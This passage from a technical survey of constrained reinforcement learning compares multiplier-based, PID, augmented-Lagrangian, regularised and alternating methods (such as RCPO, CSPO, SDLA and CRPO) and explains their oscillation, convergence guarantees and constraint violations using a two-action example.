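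Actor-critic methods take another shortcut, which is to train everything at once with different step sizes. Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad (2018), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives*, a paper they wrote in 2004, already gave policy-gradient algorithms with learned multipliers for problems such as admission control in wireless networks. Vivek Borkar published an actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs in 2005, and Shalabh Bhatnagar and K. Lakshmanan added function approximation in 2012. Tessler and colleagues brought the approach to deep networks in 2018 with Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which repeats four steps:

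1. The agent takes an action and observes the reward r, the cost c and the next state s′.
2. The critic moves its estimate V(s) towards r − λc + γV(s′), with step size η₃.
3. The policy makes actions with a positive penalised advantage more likely, with step size η₂.
4. At the end of the episode, λ changes by η₁ times the measured cost minus the limit, and stays between 0 and a cap λ_max.

RCPO uses one combined critic for reward and cost. The multiplier update uses the measured cost rather than the critic's estimate, so the engineer can constrain quantities that temporal-difference learning can't estimate, such as the average torque over an episode or the probability of a crash. The discounted cost in the critic only guides the policy.

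The step sizes depend on the iteration k and have to satisfy

Σ η_i(k) = ∞, Σ η_i(k)² < ∞, η₁(k)/η₂(k) → 0, η₂(k)/η₃(k) → 0

The infinite sum of the step sizes lets each quantity move as far as it needs to, and the finite sum of their squares makes the noise average out. The conditions on the ratios make the critic, policy and multiplier update at different speeds. For example, η₃ = k^(−0.6), η₂ = k^(−0.8) and η₁ = 1/k meet all the conditions. After a million iterations, the multiplier's step size is about one sixteenth of the policy's, and the policy's is about one sixteenth of the critic's.

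The proof treats the slower quantities as constant when it analyses a faster one. The policy and λ barely change while the critic learns, so temporal-difference learning converges to the true values for that policy and that λ. The policy then converges to a local maximum of the penalised return, because the critic is already accurate and λ is nearly constant. Each update to λ therefore uses the cost of a policy that has already adapted to the current λ, as gradient descent on D requires. If λ changed as fast as the policy, its updates would use the cost of a policy still adapting to an older λ.

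### What the 2018 theorem proves

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges almost surely to a fixed point that meets the limit. They don't prove that this point has the highest reward, and it may not, because a policy gradient may stop at a local maximum.

The theorem assumes that every local minimum of the discounted cost is feasible. If a policy's cost stays above the limit, λ keeps rising until the cost term outweighs the reward, and the policy ends up at a local minimum of the cost. Under the assumption, that minimum is feasible, so the cost can't stay above the limit. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a torque limit, where applying no torque is feasible. They also need gradient descent on the cost to be able to reach such a policy from any starting point.

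The assumption that every local minimum of the cost satisfies the limit is strong for a neural network, though Tessler and colleagues call their assumptions mild. For example, a robot might learn to squeeze between two obstacles when a longer route would avoid both. If turning slightly either way causes more collisions, its policy is at a local minimum of the cost, possibly above the limit. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, the algorithm may settle on a policy that violates the constraint, which then acts only as a penalty with a weight of at most λ_max.

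Tessler and colleagues' experiments also depart from the theory. In the robot tasks, the learning rate was 0.0003 for the policy, 0.00015 for the critic and 0.0000005 for the multiplier. The multiplier's rate was 600 times lower than the policy's, as the theory requires, but the critic, which should be fastest, had half the policy's rate. The multiplier's rate shrank by only a billionth at each update, and they list no decay for the other two. Learning rates on different loss functions aren't strictly comparable, but the theorem still can't be said to explain the results. In a separate grid-world task, where a rover had to keep its probability of hitting a rock below a limit of 1% or 50%, RCPO learned faster and with less variance than a version that trained on complete episodes without the discounted guide.

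### Oscillation in the two-action example

The two-action example is simple enough to follow the policy and λ exactly. Write the probability of the risky action as p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the logit. The penalised reward is (1 − λ)p, and its ordinary gradient with respect to x is (1 − λ)p(1 − p). The Fisher information is p(1 − p), so the natural gradient is simply 1 − λ. In continuous time, with equal speeds, training follows

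dx/dt = 1 − λ

dλ/dt = p − 0.3

The only resting point is p = 0.3 and λ = 1, which is the right answer. Training never gets there from anywhere else, because the quantity

H = ½(λ − 1)² + log(1 + e^x) − 0.3x

doesn't change over time. Its rate of change is (λ − 1)(p − 0.3) + (p − 0.3)(1 − λ), which is zero. H is lowest at the resting point and its level curves are closed loops around it, so the policy and multiplier go round the same loop forever, as long as the loop stays clear of λ = 0. Starting from p = 0.5 and λ = 1, p swings between 0.14 and 0.50 while λ swings between 0.59 and 1.41. The average of p over a full loop is exactly 0.3, as in the trajectories of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues.

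When a computer updates x and λ simultaneously in discrete steps, each step follows the tangent to the loop. Because H is strictly convex, a tangent step always ends outside the loop it started on, so training spirals outwards. With a step size of 0.1, small swings grow by about 15% over each loop of about 137 updates. If the multiplier update uses the updated policy's cost, this growth disappears to a first approximation, but the circling continues.

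Slowing the multiplier down makes the policy swing more widely in this example. Starting from p = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, p swings between about 0.11 and 0.55 when the two speeds are equal, and between almost 0 and almost 1 when λ moves at a hundredth of the policy's speed. The timescale argument fails here because the policy doesn't settle at a point that changes smoothly with λ. For a fixed λ, its logit moves at the constant rate 1 − λ until the agent almost always takes the same action, and that action switches abruptly as λ passes 1.

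Real training usually has some damping. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, start from a 1988 result by Platt and Barr about minimising a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. Gradient steps on x and the multiplier together follow the equation of a spring with friction:

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

Here α is the multiplier's learning rate, and each dot denotes a derivative with respect to training time. Training converges if the matrix A is positive definite, so curvature in the objective or the constraint provides damping. The two-action problem is linear in p, so it has no curvature to provide damping.

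Even with enough friction, a slow multiplier makes training less safe. Stooke and colleagues note that many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. These violations matter little in a simulator but a great deal when a physical robot is learning.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues observed that the standard multiplier update is what control engineers call integral control, because λ is the running total of past violations. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling fast, so λ peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The policy then overshoots and becomes too cautious.

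Their remedy adds two more terms, to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ_k = max(0, K_P Δ_k + K_I I_k + K_D ∂_k)

- Δ_k = J_c − d is the current violation,
- I_k = max(0, I_{k−1} + Δ_k) is the running total, and
- ∂_k is the rise in cost since the previous iteration, or 0 if it fell.

The proportional term drops as soon as the cost does, and the derivative term adds a penalty while the cost is still rising towards the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method.

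In the two-action example, a proportional term changes the policy's equation to dx/dt = 1 − I − K_P(p − 0.3), where I is the running total. With I in place of λ, H falls at the rate K_P(p − 0.3)², so the closed loops become inward spirals. At K_P = 1, each swing near the solution is less than a quarter the size of the one before.

Stooke and colleagues also divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ:

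(J_r − λJ_c)/(1 + λ)

Dividing the policy gradient by 1 + λ leaves the best policy for a given λ unchanged, but prevents a large λ from producing a huge policy step. At λ = 9, the reward gradient gets a weight of 0.1 and the cost gradient 0.9. The method also uses separate critics for reward and cost, because λ may change quickly.

They tested the controller on Safety Gym, simulated tasks in which robots reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. With ordinary updates, the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most environments. Raising the multiplier's learning rate removed the oscillation but reduced the reward, because the weight jumped between extremes. Adding a proportional term reduced most of the oscillation to the level of the noise across a wide range of learning rates and kept the reward relatively high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot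 in an example with a four-legged robot.

Multiplying all the rewards by 10 multiplies λ* by 10, so all the controller's gains need retuning. Stooke and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the reward gradient's length. Training on one navigation task then looked nearly the same with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

Later tests of the PID method have been mixed. In the results that Belouadah and colleagues published with CSPO, it earned a reward of 2,798 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,841 for standard min-max PPO, and both stayed under the cost limit. On two navigation tasks, CarGoal and PointGoal, it earned only about 6, compared with 28 and 22 for the standard version. But it earned more than standard min-max PPO in all 18 settings of HASARD, a benchmark where the agent sees only camera images. A drawback of the PID method is that someone has to choose its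 three gains, and the values used were probably a poor fit for the navigation tasks.

### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian keeps the learned multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty on the violation. The policy then responds to an effective weight of

max(0, λ + ρ(J_c − d))

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-action example this has the same damping effect as a proportional term with K_P = ρ. It also avoids the flaw of a quadratic penalty alone, which leaves the policy slightly over the limit at any finite strength. As λ settles at 1, the policy settles at p = 0.3 exactly. Stooke and colleagues point out that in general the penalty also adds a curvature term to the friction matrix, which may not help convergence, and they prefer to alter only the multiplier.

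Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad used an augmented Lagrangian in 2004, and two papers from 2026 apply the idea to modern policies. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds it into PPO's clipped updates so that the penalty factor doesn't have to be impractically large. They trained a robot arm to assemble gears in simulation, then ran the policy on real hardware without further training. The policy succeeded substantially more often and applied less peak force to the parts.

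*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) applies the augmented Lagrangian to diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Its method, ALGD, uses the augmented Lagrangian as the energy function that guides this process. The quadratic term makes the energy landscape more convex, which makes sampling more stable without changing the optimal distribution of actions. ALGD earned competitive rewards with lower safety costs than earlier methods. Drawing 16 samples instead of 2 raised its computing time on one task only from 5.3 to 5.9 milliseconds.

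### CSPO: scaling the correction by the slope of the cost

A penalty of fixed strength ignores how sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters. If the cost is 10 over the limit and its gradient has length 50, a parameter step of length 0.2 is enough to get back. If the gradient has length 5, the step has to be 2. Belouadah and colleagues build this into CSPO (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization), published in June 2026, which uses an effective weight of

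λ + α · max(0, g) / (‖∇g‖² + ε)

where g is the violation J_c − d and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The factor α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove. The correction is zero whenever the policy meets the limit, so the augmented problem has the same solutions as the original one, in the sense of satisfying the same first-order optimality conditions. The convergence proof guarantees only an approximate stationary point, and halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of iterations by 64.

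CSPO met the cost limit on all nine simulated robot tasks and earned more reward than standard min-max PPO on eight, including 1,692 against 607 on Hopper. Some of the differences are well within the noise of five training runs, such as 2,008 ± 416 against 1,841 ± 447 on HalfCheetah. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, so the method still needs some tuning.

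With the scaling, CSPO took an average of 2.3 training epochs to get back under the limit on the Humanoid task where the cost gradient was small, and 6.2 where it was large. Belouadah and colleagues regard the slower recovery as deliberate, since smaller corrections where the gradient is large avoid overshooting and preserve reward. They also warn that the gradient estimate becomes unreliable when costs are rare or change abruptly.

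### Structural Dual Adaptation

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the running total altogether. They start from the fact that L is linear in λ for a fixed policy. The λ that minimises it is therefore 0 if the cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed value if it is above, with nothing in between. Their method, SDLA, replaces this jump with a smooth response. After each batch of episodes it minimises

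τ log E[e^((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

over λ, where R and C are the reward and cost of an episode, c is the average cost, and τ and β are settings. The minimum satisfies

λ = β(c + m(λ) − d)

unless λ hits zero or its cap. Here m(λ) is a second average of the cost, which gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised reward. A search of 15 steps finds the answer, so the multiplier needs no learning rate.

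If every episode has the same cost, m equals c, and the policy is penalized once its cost exceeds half the limit. With a limit of 25 and β = 0.1, λ is 0 at a cost of 12.5, 0.5 at a cost of 15, and 2.5 at the limit.

Without a running total, though, nothing forces the final cost to equal the limit. In the two-action example, the policy stops changing only when λ = 1, where m = p, so p = (0.3 + 1/β)/2. This equals the limit of 0.3 only if β = 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Doubling β gives p = 0.225, which wastes reward, and halving it gives p = 0.45, which breaks the limit. Yu and colleagues' optimality result has the same condition, β = λ*/m(λ*), so an engineer would have to know the right weight to set β exactly. Their convergence proof covers only tabular policies with an entropy bonus, and it requires that the policy and the multiplier not react too strongly to each other.

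The choice of β mattered much less in the experiments. On the Ant task, values from 0.1 to infinity all kept the final average cost under 25, with rewards between 3,086 and 3,200. On HASARD, SDLA was the only method tested whose average cost met the limit in all 18 settings. In each setting, it also had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. For example, it earned 19.5 on the easiest level of the Armament Burden task, while the PID method earned 9.0. The other methods' results came from archived runs, so the comparison is not fully controlled. SDLA also earned more than the average human player in six of the 18 settings.

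On Ant, the method reduced the share of training updates above the cost limit from 38.7% with standard min-max PPO to 6.7%. On Walker2d, the share fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. The method's multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as the standard one, which suggests that delay causes more of the violations than abrupt changes in the weight do. Starting the penalty early explains part of the gain. On Ant, a simpler variant that waited for the weighted cost to reach the limit exceeded the limit in 52.9% of updates, compared with 24.8% for one that started at half the limit. Adding the current average cost to the signal produced the remaining drop to 6.7%.

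## What do the convergence proofs guarantee about the policy one would deploy?

Many convergence proofs for min-max methods cover only the average of the policies produced during training, but an engineer who stops a run has the policy from the last update. In the two-action example, where p can circle between 0.14 and 0.50, that policy may take the risky action far more often than the limit of 0.3 allows, even though the average over each loop meets the limit exactly.

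### Guarantees about the average

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a convergence result for NPG-PD in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*. Each iteration takes one natural-gradient step on the policy and one gradient step on the multiplier. The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a separate policy parameter for every state-action pair, exact values for the current policy, and per-step rewards and costs between 0 and 1.

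The theorem also assumes Slater's condition, that some policy's cost is at least ξ below the limit, for some ξ > 0. This keeps the multiplier bounded, because λ* is at most the reward that policy gives up relative to the best feasible policy, divided by ξ. In the two-action example, the always-safe policy's cost is 0.3 below the limit and its reward is 0.3 less than the best feasible policy's, so λ* is at most 1, which is its actual value. If the limit is 0 and costs are never negative, no policy can be strictly below the limit, so the theorem doesn't apply.

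After T iterations, the theorem gives

average reward shortfall ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)² √T)

average violation ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √T)

Reducing the error to ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations, regardless of the number of states, but the constants are large. At γ = 0.99, the first bound is 70,000/√T. No policy can earn more than 100, so the bound is uninformative until T passes 490,000. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 would take 4.9 billion iterations. Real runs may converge much faster than this worst case.

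The proof has to use averages because a policy update always improves J_r − λJ_c for the current λ, but may make either the reward or the cost worse. Over a whole run, the policy does nearly as well as any fixed policy would have done against the same sequence of multipliers, and the multiplier does nearly as well as any fixed multiplier would have done. Combining these two results gives the bounds.

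In such an average, slack in one iteration cancels a violation in another. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an algorithm could break the limit every second episode and still have an average violation of zero. Ding and colleagues also show that training against a slightly stricter limit brings the average violation to zero, but individual policies can still exceed the limit.

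### Turning the average into a policy

The usual way to use such a theorem is to store all T policies and draw one at random, which gives a mixture policy. The mixture's expected cost meets the guarantee, but that cost is averaged over the draw, so the policy drawn may not meet it. Suppose the stored policies in the two-action example are 70% always-safe and 30% always-risky. If a company draws one policy for each of 1,000 robots, about 300 will take the risky action every time. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, make the same objection and add that practitioners deploy the last policy to avoid storing them all, although the last policy has no guarantee.

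It is also possible to build one policy with the average reward and cost, by averaging occupancy measures. Li, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, do this with weights w_t that favour later policies:

π(a|s) = Σ_t w_t x_t(s, a) / Σ_t w_t x_t(s)

Here x_t(s) is the share of time that policy t spends in state s. Weighting by x_t(s) differs from simply averaging the action probabilities. Suppose one policy spends 90% of its time in a state and never takes the risky action there, while another spends 10% of its time there and always takes it. If the two policies have equal weight, the combined policy takes the risky action there with probability 0.1, whereas averaging the action probabilities would give 0.5. The algorithm needs only about 1/ε iterations, up to logarithmic factors, but it requires every policy's occupancy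 measure, which is impractical for a robot that steers by camera. Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't solve this, because the averaged network generally doesn't represent the combined policy.

### What "ε-feasible" permits

Even a guarantee for one policy usually comes with a tolerance. A policy is ε-feasible if its expected cost is at most d + ε, and Li and colleagues call it ε-optimal if its reward is also within ε of the best feasible reward. The tolerance is in the same units as the total cost, so with a limit of 25, an ε of 1 permits an expected cost of 26. In the two-action example, an ε of 0.05 permits the risky action in 35% of episodes. Like the limit, the tolerance applies only to the average over episodes.

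An engineer who can't accept any excess over the limit d can train against d − ε instead, if some policy stays strictly below d − ε. This gives up some reward. Many theorems also show only that the error is of order ε, with a constant that depends on the problem, so they don't determine exactly how large the margin should be.

### Entropy regularisation

A last-iterate guarantee applies to the final policy itself. The most common way to get one is to add a small bonus for randomness to the policy's objective. In the two-action example, the policy's entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to p is −x, where x is the logit. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the training equations become

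dx/dt = 1 − λ − 0.1x

dλ/dt = p − 0.3

Training can stay at a point only if both rates are zero there. The second equation requires p = 0.3, so x = log(0.3/0.7) = −0.847. The first equation then gives λ = 1 + 0.0847, or about 1.085.

To check that training gets there, take the quantity that stayed constant on the old loops and centre it on the new multiplier:

H = ½(λ − 1.085)² + log(1 + e^x) − 0.3x

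With entropy included, H changes at the rate −0.1(p − 0.3)(x + 0.847). The two factors in brackets always have the same sign, so H falls whenever p differs from 0.3, and the loops become inward spirals. Near the solution, each loop is about half the size of the one before. With discrete steps of 0.1, the swings shrink by about 42% over each loop of 137 updates, whereas without entropy they grew by 15%.

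The entropy bonus also removes the tie that made λ* uninformative. For a fixed λ, the best policy is now p = 1/(1 + e^((λ − 1)/0.1)), which falls smoothly from 0.73 at λ = 0.9 to 0.27 at λ = 1.1. At λ = 1, only the bonus affects which policy is best, so p is 0.5. Bringing p down to 0.3 requires a λ slightly above 1.

The entropy bonus does not reduce reward here, because the limit already fixes p. In a larger problem it makes the agent take some inferior actions, so a more accurate answer needs a smaller entropy weight. A smaller weight provides less damping, so the steps must also be smaller. In this example the step size must stay below about 0.48 when the entropy weight is 0.1, and below 0.048 when it is 0.01.

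### Regularising the multiplier

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, combine the entropy bonus with a quadratic penalty on the multiplier in an algorithm called RPG-PD. The penalty makes λ leak a little at each update:

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_c − d)

The algorithm also keeps λ between zero and an upper bound. The leak adds more damping, but unlike the entropy bonus, it moves the policy over the limit. At equilibrium, the constraint violation must offset the leak, so J_c − d = τλ. With a weight of 0.1 on both the entropy bonus and the leak, the two-action example settles at p = 0.404, about a third over the limit. Lowering only the leak's weight to 0.01 gives p = 0.311.

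To bring the error down to ε, the theorem therefore sets the regularisation weight τ proportional to ε² and the step size η proportional to ε⁴. The distance to the regularised solution shrinks by a fraction of about ητ per iteration, so training takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ iterations, and halving ε multiplies that number by 64. Every policy after that is ε-optimal, but the theorem doesn't limit constraint violations during the earlier iterations.

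*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) regularises only the multiplier, with a weight ω. For any policy over the limit, the best multiplier is then (J_c − d)/ω, and substituting it back gives a penalty of (J_c − d)²/(2ω). This is the quadratic exterior penalty again, so at ω = 0.1 the two-action example settles at p = 0.4.

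Their algorithm handles several constraints and continuous states and actions, but the proof assumes a form of gradient domination, meaning that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy. A neural network with poor local optima would break this assumption. Under further conditions on the exploration noise, they prove that an engineer can train a randomised policy, switch off its noise, and deploy the resulting deterministic policy, which will be nearly optimal.

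### Optimistic gradients

OPG-PD, the second algorithm in the paper that introduced RPG-PD, damps the loops without changing the objective. It takes a trial step using the previous gradient, computes the gradient at the trial point, and applies that gradient from the starting point. On a circular path, the trial point lies slightly ahead, where the direction of travel has turned inwards relative to the direction at the starting point.

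In the two-action example, this algorithm changes p directly, by η(1 − λ)/2 per step, rather than through the logit. With η = 0.1, plain steps of this kind make the loop about 25% larger each time round, while optimistic steps make it about 20% smaller. With optimistic steps, training settles at exactly p = 0.3 and λ = 1, because no regularisation shifts the answer.

Ding and colleagues prove that a bound on OPG-PD's distance from the set of solutions shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. The number of iterations therefore grows only with the square of log(1/ε). The theorem requires that all optimal policies visit the states in the same proportions and that the agent could start in any state. A robot that always starts from the same pose fails the second condition. The constant factor also depends on properties of the problem that an engineer won't know, and it may be so close to 1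 that progress is very slow.

In a small experiment, Ding and colleagues compared RPG-PD and OPG-PD with NPG-PD and the PID method. NPG-PD oscillated and its last policy broke the constraint, while the last policies of RPG-PD and OPG-PD met it. OPG-PD reached the highest reward, and RPG-PD's reward was slightly lower because of the regularisation. The PID method barely oscillated, but its reward was much lower. All four methods used a step size of 0.1, which may not have suited the PID controller.

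### Dual descent with an unfinished policy

The tracking argument in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in October, shows how far the policy can lag behind the multiplier without spoiling the final result. The paper starts from dual descent, which moves λ down the slope of the dual function, but replaces the best policy for the current λ with an approximate one. The algorithm repeats three steps:

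1. Starting from the previous policy, take K natural-gradient steps on the reward minus λ times the cost, plus an entropy bonus of weight τ.
2. Compute the cost J_c of the resulting policy.
3. Set λ ← (1 − βμ)λ + β(J_c − d), then clip it to a range whose upper end comes from Slater's condition.

Here β is the multiplier's step size and μ sets the leak. After the last round, the algorithm freezes λ and trains a new policy for it, starting again from the initial policy. The number of steps this takes grows only with log(1/ε). The "last iterate" is therefore a policy trained for the final multiplier, rather than the policy in use when the loop ended.

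Let Φ measure the gap between the current policy and the best policy for the current λ. With one constraint, the gap after the next round satisfies

Φ_next ≤ ½(1 + γ)γ^(K−1) × [ Φ + 2|Δλ|/(1 − γ)² ]

where Δλ is the change in the multiplier. The factor in front is below 1, so the policy steps remove part of the old gap, while the change in λ adds to it by moving the target. If λ moves slowly enough, the policy stays close to its target even with K = 1. The timescale proofs of 2018 relied on ratios of step sizes that tend to zero, whereas this inequality works with fixed step sizes.

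The inequality allows a large lag when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99 and K = 1, each round removes only 0.5% of the gap, and Φ can settle as high as four million times |Δλ|. The theorem therefore makes β proportional to ε⁴. The two-action example has no lag, because its actions have no later consequences and one step of the size used in the theorem gives the best policy.

Lu and colleagues count the policy-gradient evaluations needed for an error of order ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the count is 1/ε² if the algorithm solves each policy problem almost completely, and 1/ε⁵ if it takes a single step. A warm start, in which the first policy is nearly optimal for the first λ, lowers the count for K steps to

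1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K)

The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2 and 2.375 for K = 3, and it approaches 2 as K grows. A warm start helps because, close to the target, each policy step roughly squares the error instead of removing a fixed fraction of it. Squaring reduces the error only if it is already small, and at γ = 0.99 the bound guarantees progress only when the error in the log-probabilities, plus the effect of the change in λ, is below about 0.01.

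The table compares these rates with earlier last-iterate results, including those for a 2022 dual-descent method by Ying, Ding and Lavaei and the augmented Lagrangian method that Lu and colleagues published in May 2026. "Inner loop" means the method must solve a policy problem accurately before each multiplier update.

| Method | Evaluations, up to logarithmic factors | Effect of halving ε | Main restrictions besides Slater's condition |
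|---|---|---|---|
| Ying, Ding and Lavaei | 1/ε² | × 4 | Inner loop; agent may start in any state |
| RPG-PD, Ding and colleagues | 1/ε⁶ | × 64 | Proved for one constraint |
| OPG-PD, Ding and colleagues | log²(1/ε) | Small increase | Proved for one constraint; agent may start in any state; unknown constants |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | × 1,024 | Episodes of fixed length |
| Augmented Lagrangian, Lu and colleagues | 1/ε⁶ | × 64 | Inner loop; agent may start in any state |
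| Dual descent, full solution, Lu and colleagues | 1/ε² | × 4 | Inner loop |
| Dual descent, one step, Lu and colleagues | 1/ε⁵ | × 32 | None |
| Dual descent, one step and warm start, Lu and colleagues | 1/ε^3.5 | × 11 | Nearly optimal first policy |

The October paper's main advance is arguably that it no longer requires the agent to be able to start in any state, a condition most physical systems don't meet. Its new one-step method also handles several constraints and needs no inner loop. The convergence rates are upper bounds, so a method with a worse exponent isn't necessarily slower in practice. They count exact gradient evaluations, not episodes of experience, and the extension to simplified function approximation works only when value errors are small.

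In a small tabular test, the warm-started one-step method converged faster than five earlier last-iterate methods, without oscillating. Lu and colleagues leave testing it on large control tasks to future work. Their augmented Lagrangian method performed about as well as standard min-max PPO and constrained policy optimization (CPO), a trust-region method, on simulated robots from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. Those robot experiments used neural-network policies, which the proof doesn't cover.

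### Violations during training

A last-iterate theorem alone does not limit the harm done before training reaches the final policy. Of the last-iterate results above, only the one by Müller and colleagues also bounds total violations during training.

One proof bounds the sum of max(0, J_c − d) over all training episodes, so a safe episode can't cancel an unsafe one. The algorithm combines entropy and multiplier regularisation with systematic exploration of an unknown environment. The proof shows that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, which makes violations above any fixed size increasingly rare. The total can still grow without limit. For instance, if it grew with the square root of the number of episodes, it would be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. The proof covers finite state and action sets and fixed-length episodes.

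### Keeping the multiplier running after training

The state-augmentation method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues makes λ part of the state and doesn't require training to converge to a single behaviour. It samples λ from a range during training and updates it only during execution. During execution, the policy's parameters stay fixed, but its behaviour changes with λ.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues compared the augmented policy with ordinary min-max training on the task of dividing time between three places. The augmented policy changed its behaviour as soon as a multiplier crossed 1. The ordinary method took about 8,000 rollouts to relearn the behaviour, and the multiplier grew larger in the meantime, so its temporary violations were larger. Both methods met the requirements on average. In a continuous version, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions,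 and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to teams of agents that agree on multipliers by exchanging messages. The constraint violation approaches zero as the multiplier's step size shrinks or the agents exchange more messages. The experiments used a fixed step size, with which the multiplier came close to its best value but was not guaranteed to reach it.

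The running total in λ also limits how far the agent can exceed its allowance. If λ starts at zero, it equals η times the total excess cost, apart from clipping at zero, which can only raise it. So at any time

total excess cost so far ≤ λ/η

In the two-action example with η = 0.1, the agent takes the safe action whenever λ is above 1, so λ never exceeds 1.07. The total excess therefore never exceeds 10.7, however long the agent runs.

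But most of that excess comes at the start. While λ climbs from 0 to 1, the agent takes the risky action in 15 consecutive episodes. Starting λ near 1 would avoid this, if the engineer knew the right value. A larger η would shorten the run of risky episodes but weaken the guarantee on reward. *Saute RL* (2022) also adds information to the state, but it is designed for safety in almost every run rather than on average over the long run.

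## How do alternating methods switch between reward and safety?

An alternating method switches between reward steps and cost steps without a multiplier, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a learning rate for one. Xu and colleagues proposed the best-known version, Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO), in 2021. Many later methods replace its abrupt switch with steps that account for both objectives at once.

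### CRPO, step by step

CRPO runs for T rounds. In each round:

1. Temporal-difference learning trains one critic for the reward and one for each cost, under the current policy.
2. The algorithm averages each cost critic's values over the starting states and the actions the policy takes there. This gives an estimate of the expected total cost and needs no further experience.
3. If every estimate is at most its limit plus a small tolerance, the algorithm adds the current policy to a list and takes one step to raise the reward.
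4. If any estimate is higher than that, the algorithm picks one of the violated constraints, takes one step to lower that cost, and leaves the policy off the list.

After the last round, it draws one policy at random from the list. The steps can use any standard algorithm, such as natural policy gradient, TRPO or PPO. The starting policy doesn't have to meet the limits.

In the two-action example, a natural-gradient step on the reward adds δ to the logit, and a step on the cost subtracts δ. Near p = 0.3, the slope of p with respect to the logit is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so each step changes p by about 0.21δ. Suppose δ is 0.1, the tolerance is zero and training starts at p = 0.5. Nine cost steps bring p down to 0.289, which passes the test. The next step therefore raises p to 0.310, which fails, and the step after that returns it to 0.289. Training alternates between these two values forever, but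 only p = 0.289 is on the list, so the output meets the limit. With a tolerance of 0.02, training alternates between 0.310 and 0.332, and the output is 0.310, slightly over the limit.

The swing is much narrower than in min-max training, where p cycled between 0.14 and 0.50 from the same start. A smaller δ narrows the swing further.

The ratio of cost steps to reward steps plays the same role as the multiplier in a min-max method. If each step is proportional to its gradient and training stays around the cost limit, N_r reward steps cancel N_c cost steps, so g_r = (N_c/N_r) g_c, where g_r and g_c are the gradients of expected reward and expected cost. A min-max method meets the same condition when its multiplier λ settles at N_c/N_r. In the two-action example, the steps alternate one for one, and the best multiplier is 1.

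CRPO's test sets this ratio automatically, but some alternating methods leave it to the engineer. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) tested one of these, CHPO, with several values for the share of updates that lower the cost. The results varied substantially with the share, and no value gave a consistently better trade-off across four tasks. Fixing the share is much like fixing λ in a weighted sum, because the engineer again has to tune the value.

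### What the CRPO theorem guarantees

For finitely many states and actions, Xu and colleagues prove that with high probability the expected reward shortfall and the expected violation are both at most

C √(SA) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and C is a constant. An error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Each round also needs roughly T temporal-difference updates to make the critics accurate enough, so the total number of those updates grows as 1/ε⁴.

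The proof tracks the distance between the current policy and the best feasible policy, π*. Apart from estimation error, a cost step happens only when the cost exceeds the limit by more than the tolerance. Since π* meets the limit, each cost step moves the policy closer to π* by at least a fixed amount. The starting distance is finite, so cost steps can't fill the whole run unless reward steps keep moving the policy away from π*, which requires policies that already get more reward than π*. Therefore, either the list is long and its average reward approaches that of π*, or the listed policies already get at least as much reward as π* on average.

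This guarantee is stronger in one respect than the min-max guarantees about averages, because every policy on CRPO's list has passed the test individually, so slack in one can't offset a violation by another. The reward guarantee still holds only on average over the list, and the theorem doesn't cover the last policy of the run. The theorem doesn't assume Slater's condition, so it applies to a limit of zero, which the theorem for the min-max method NPG-PD excludes.

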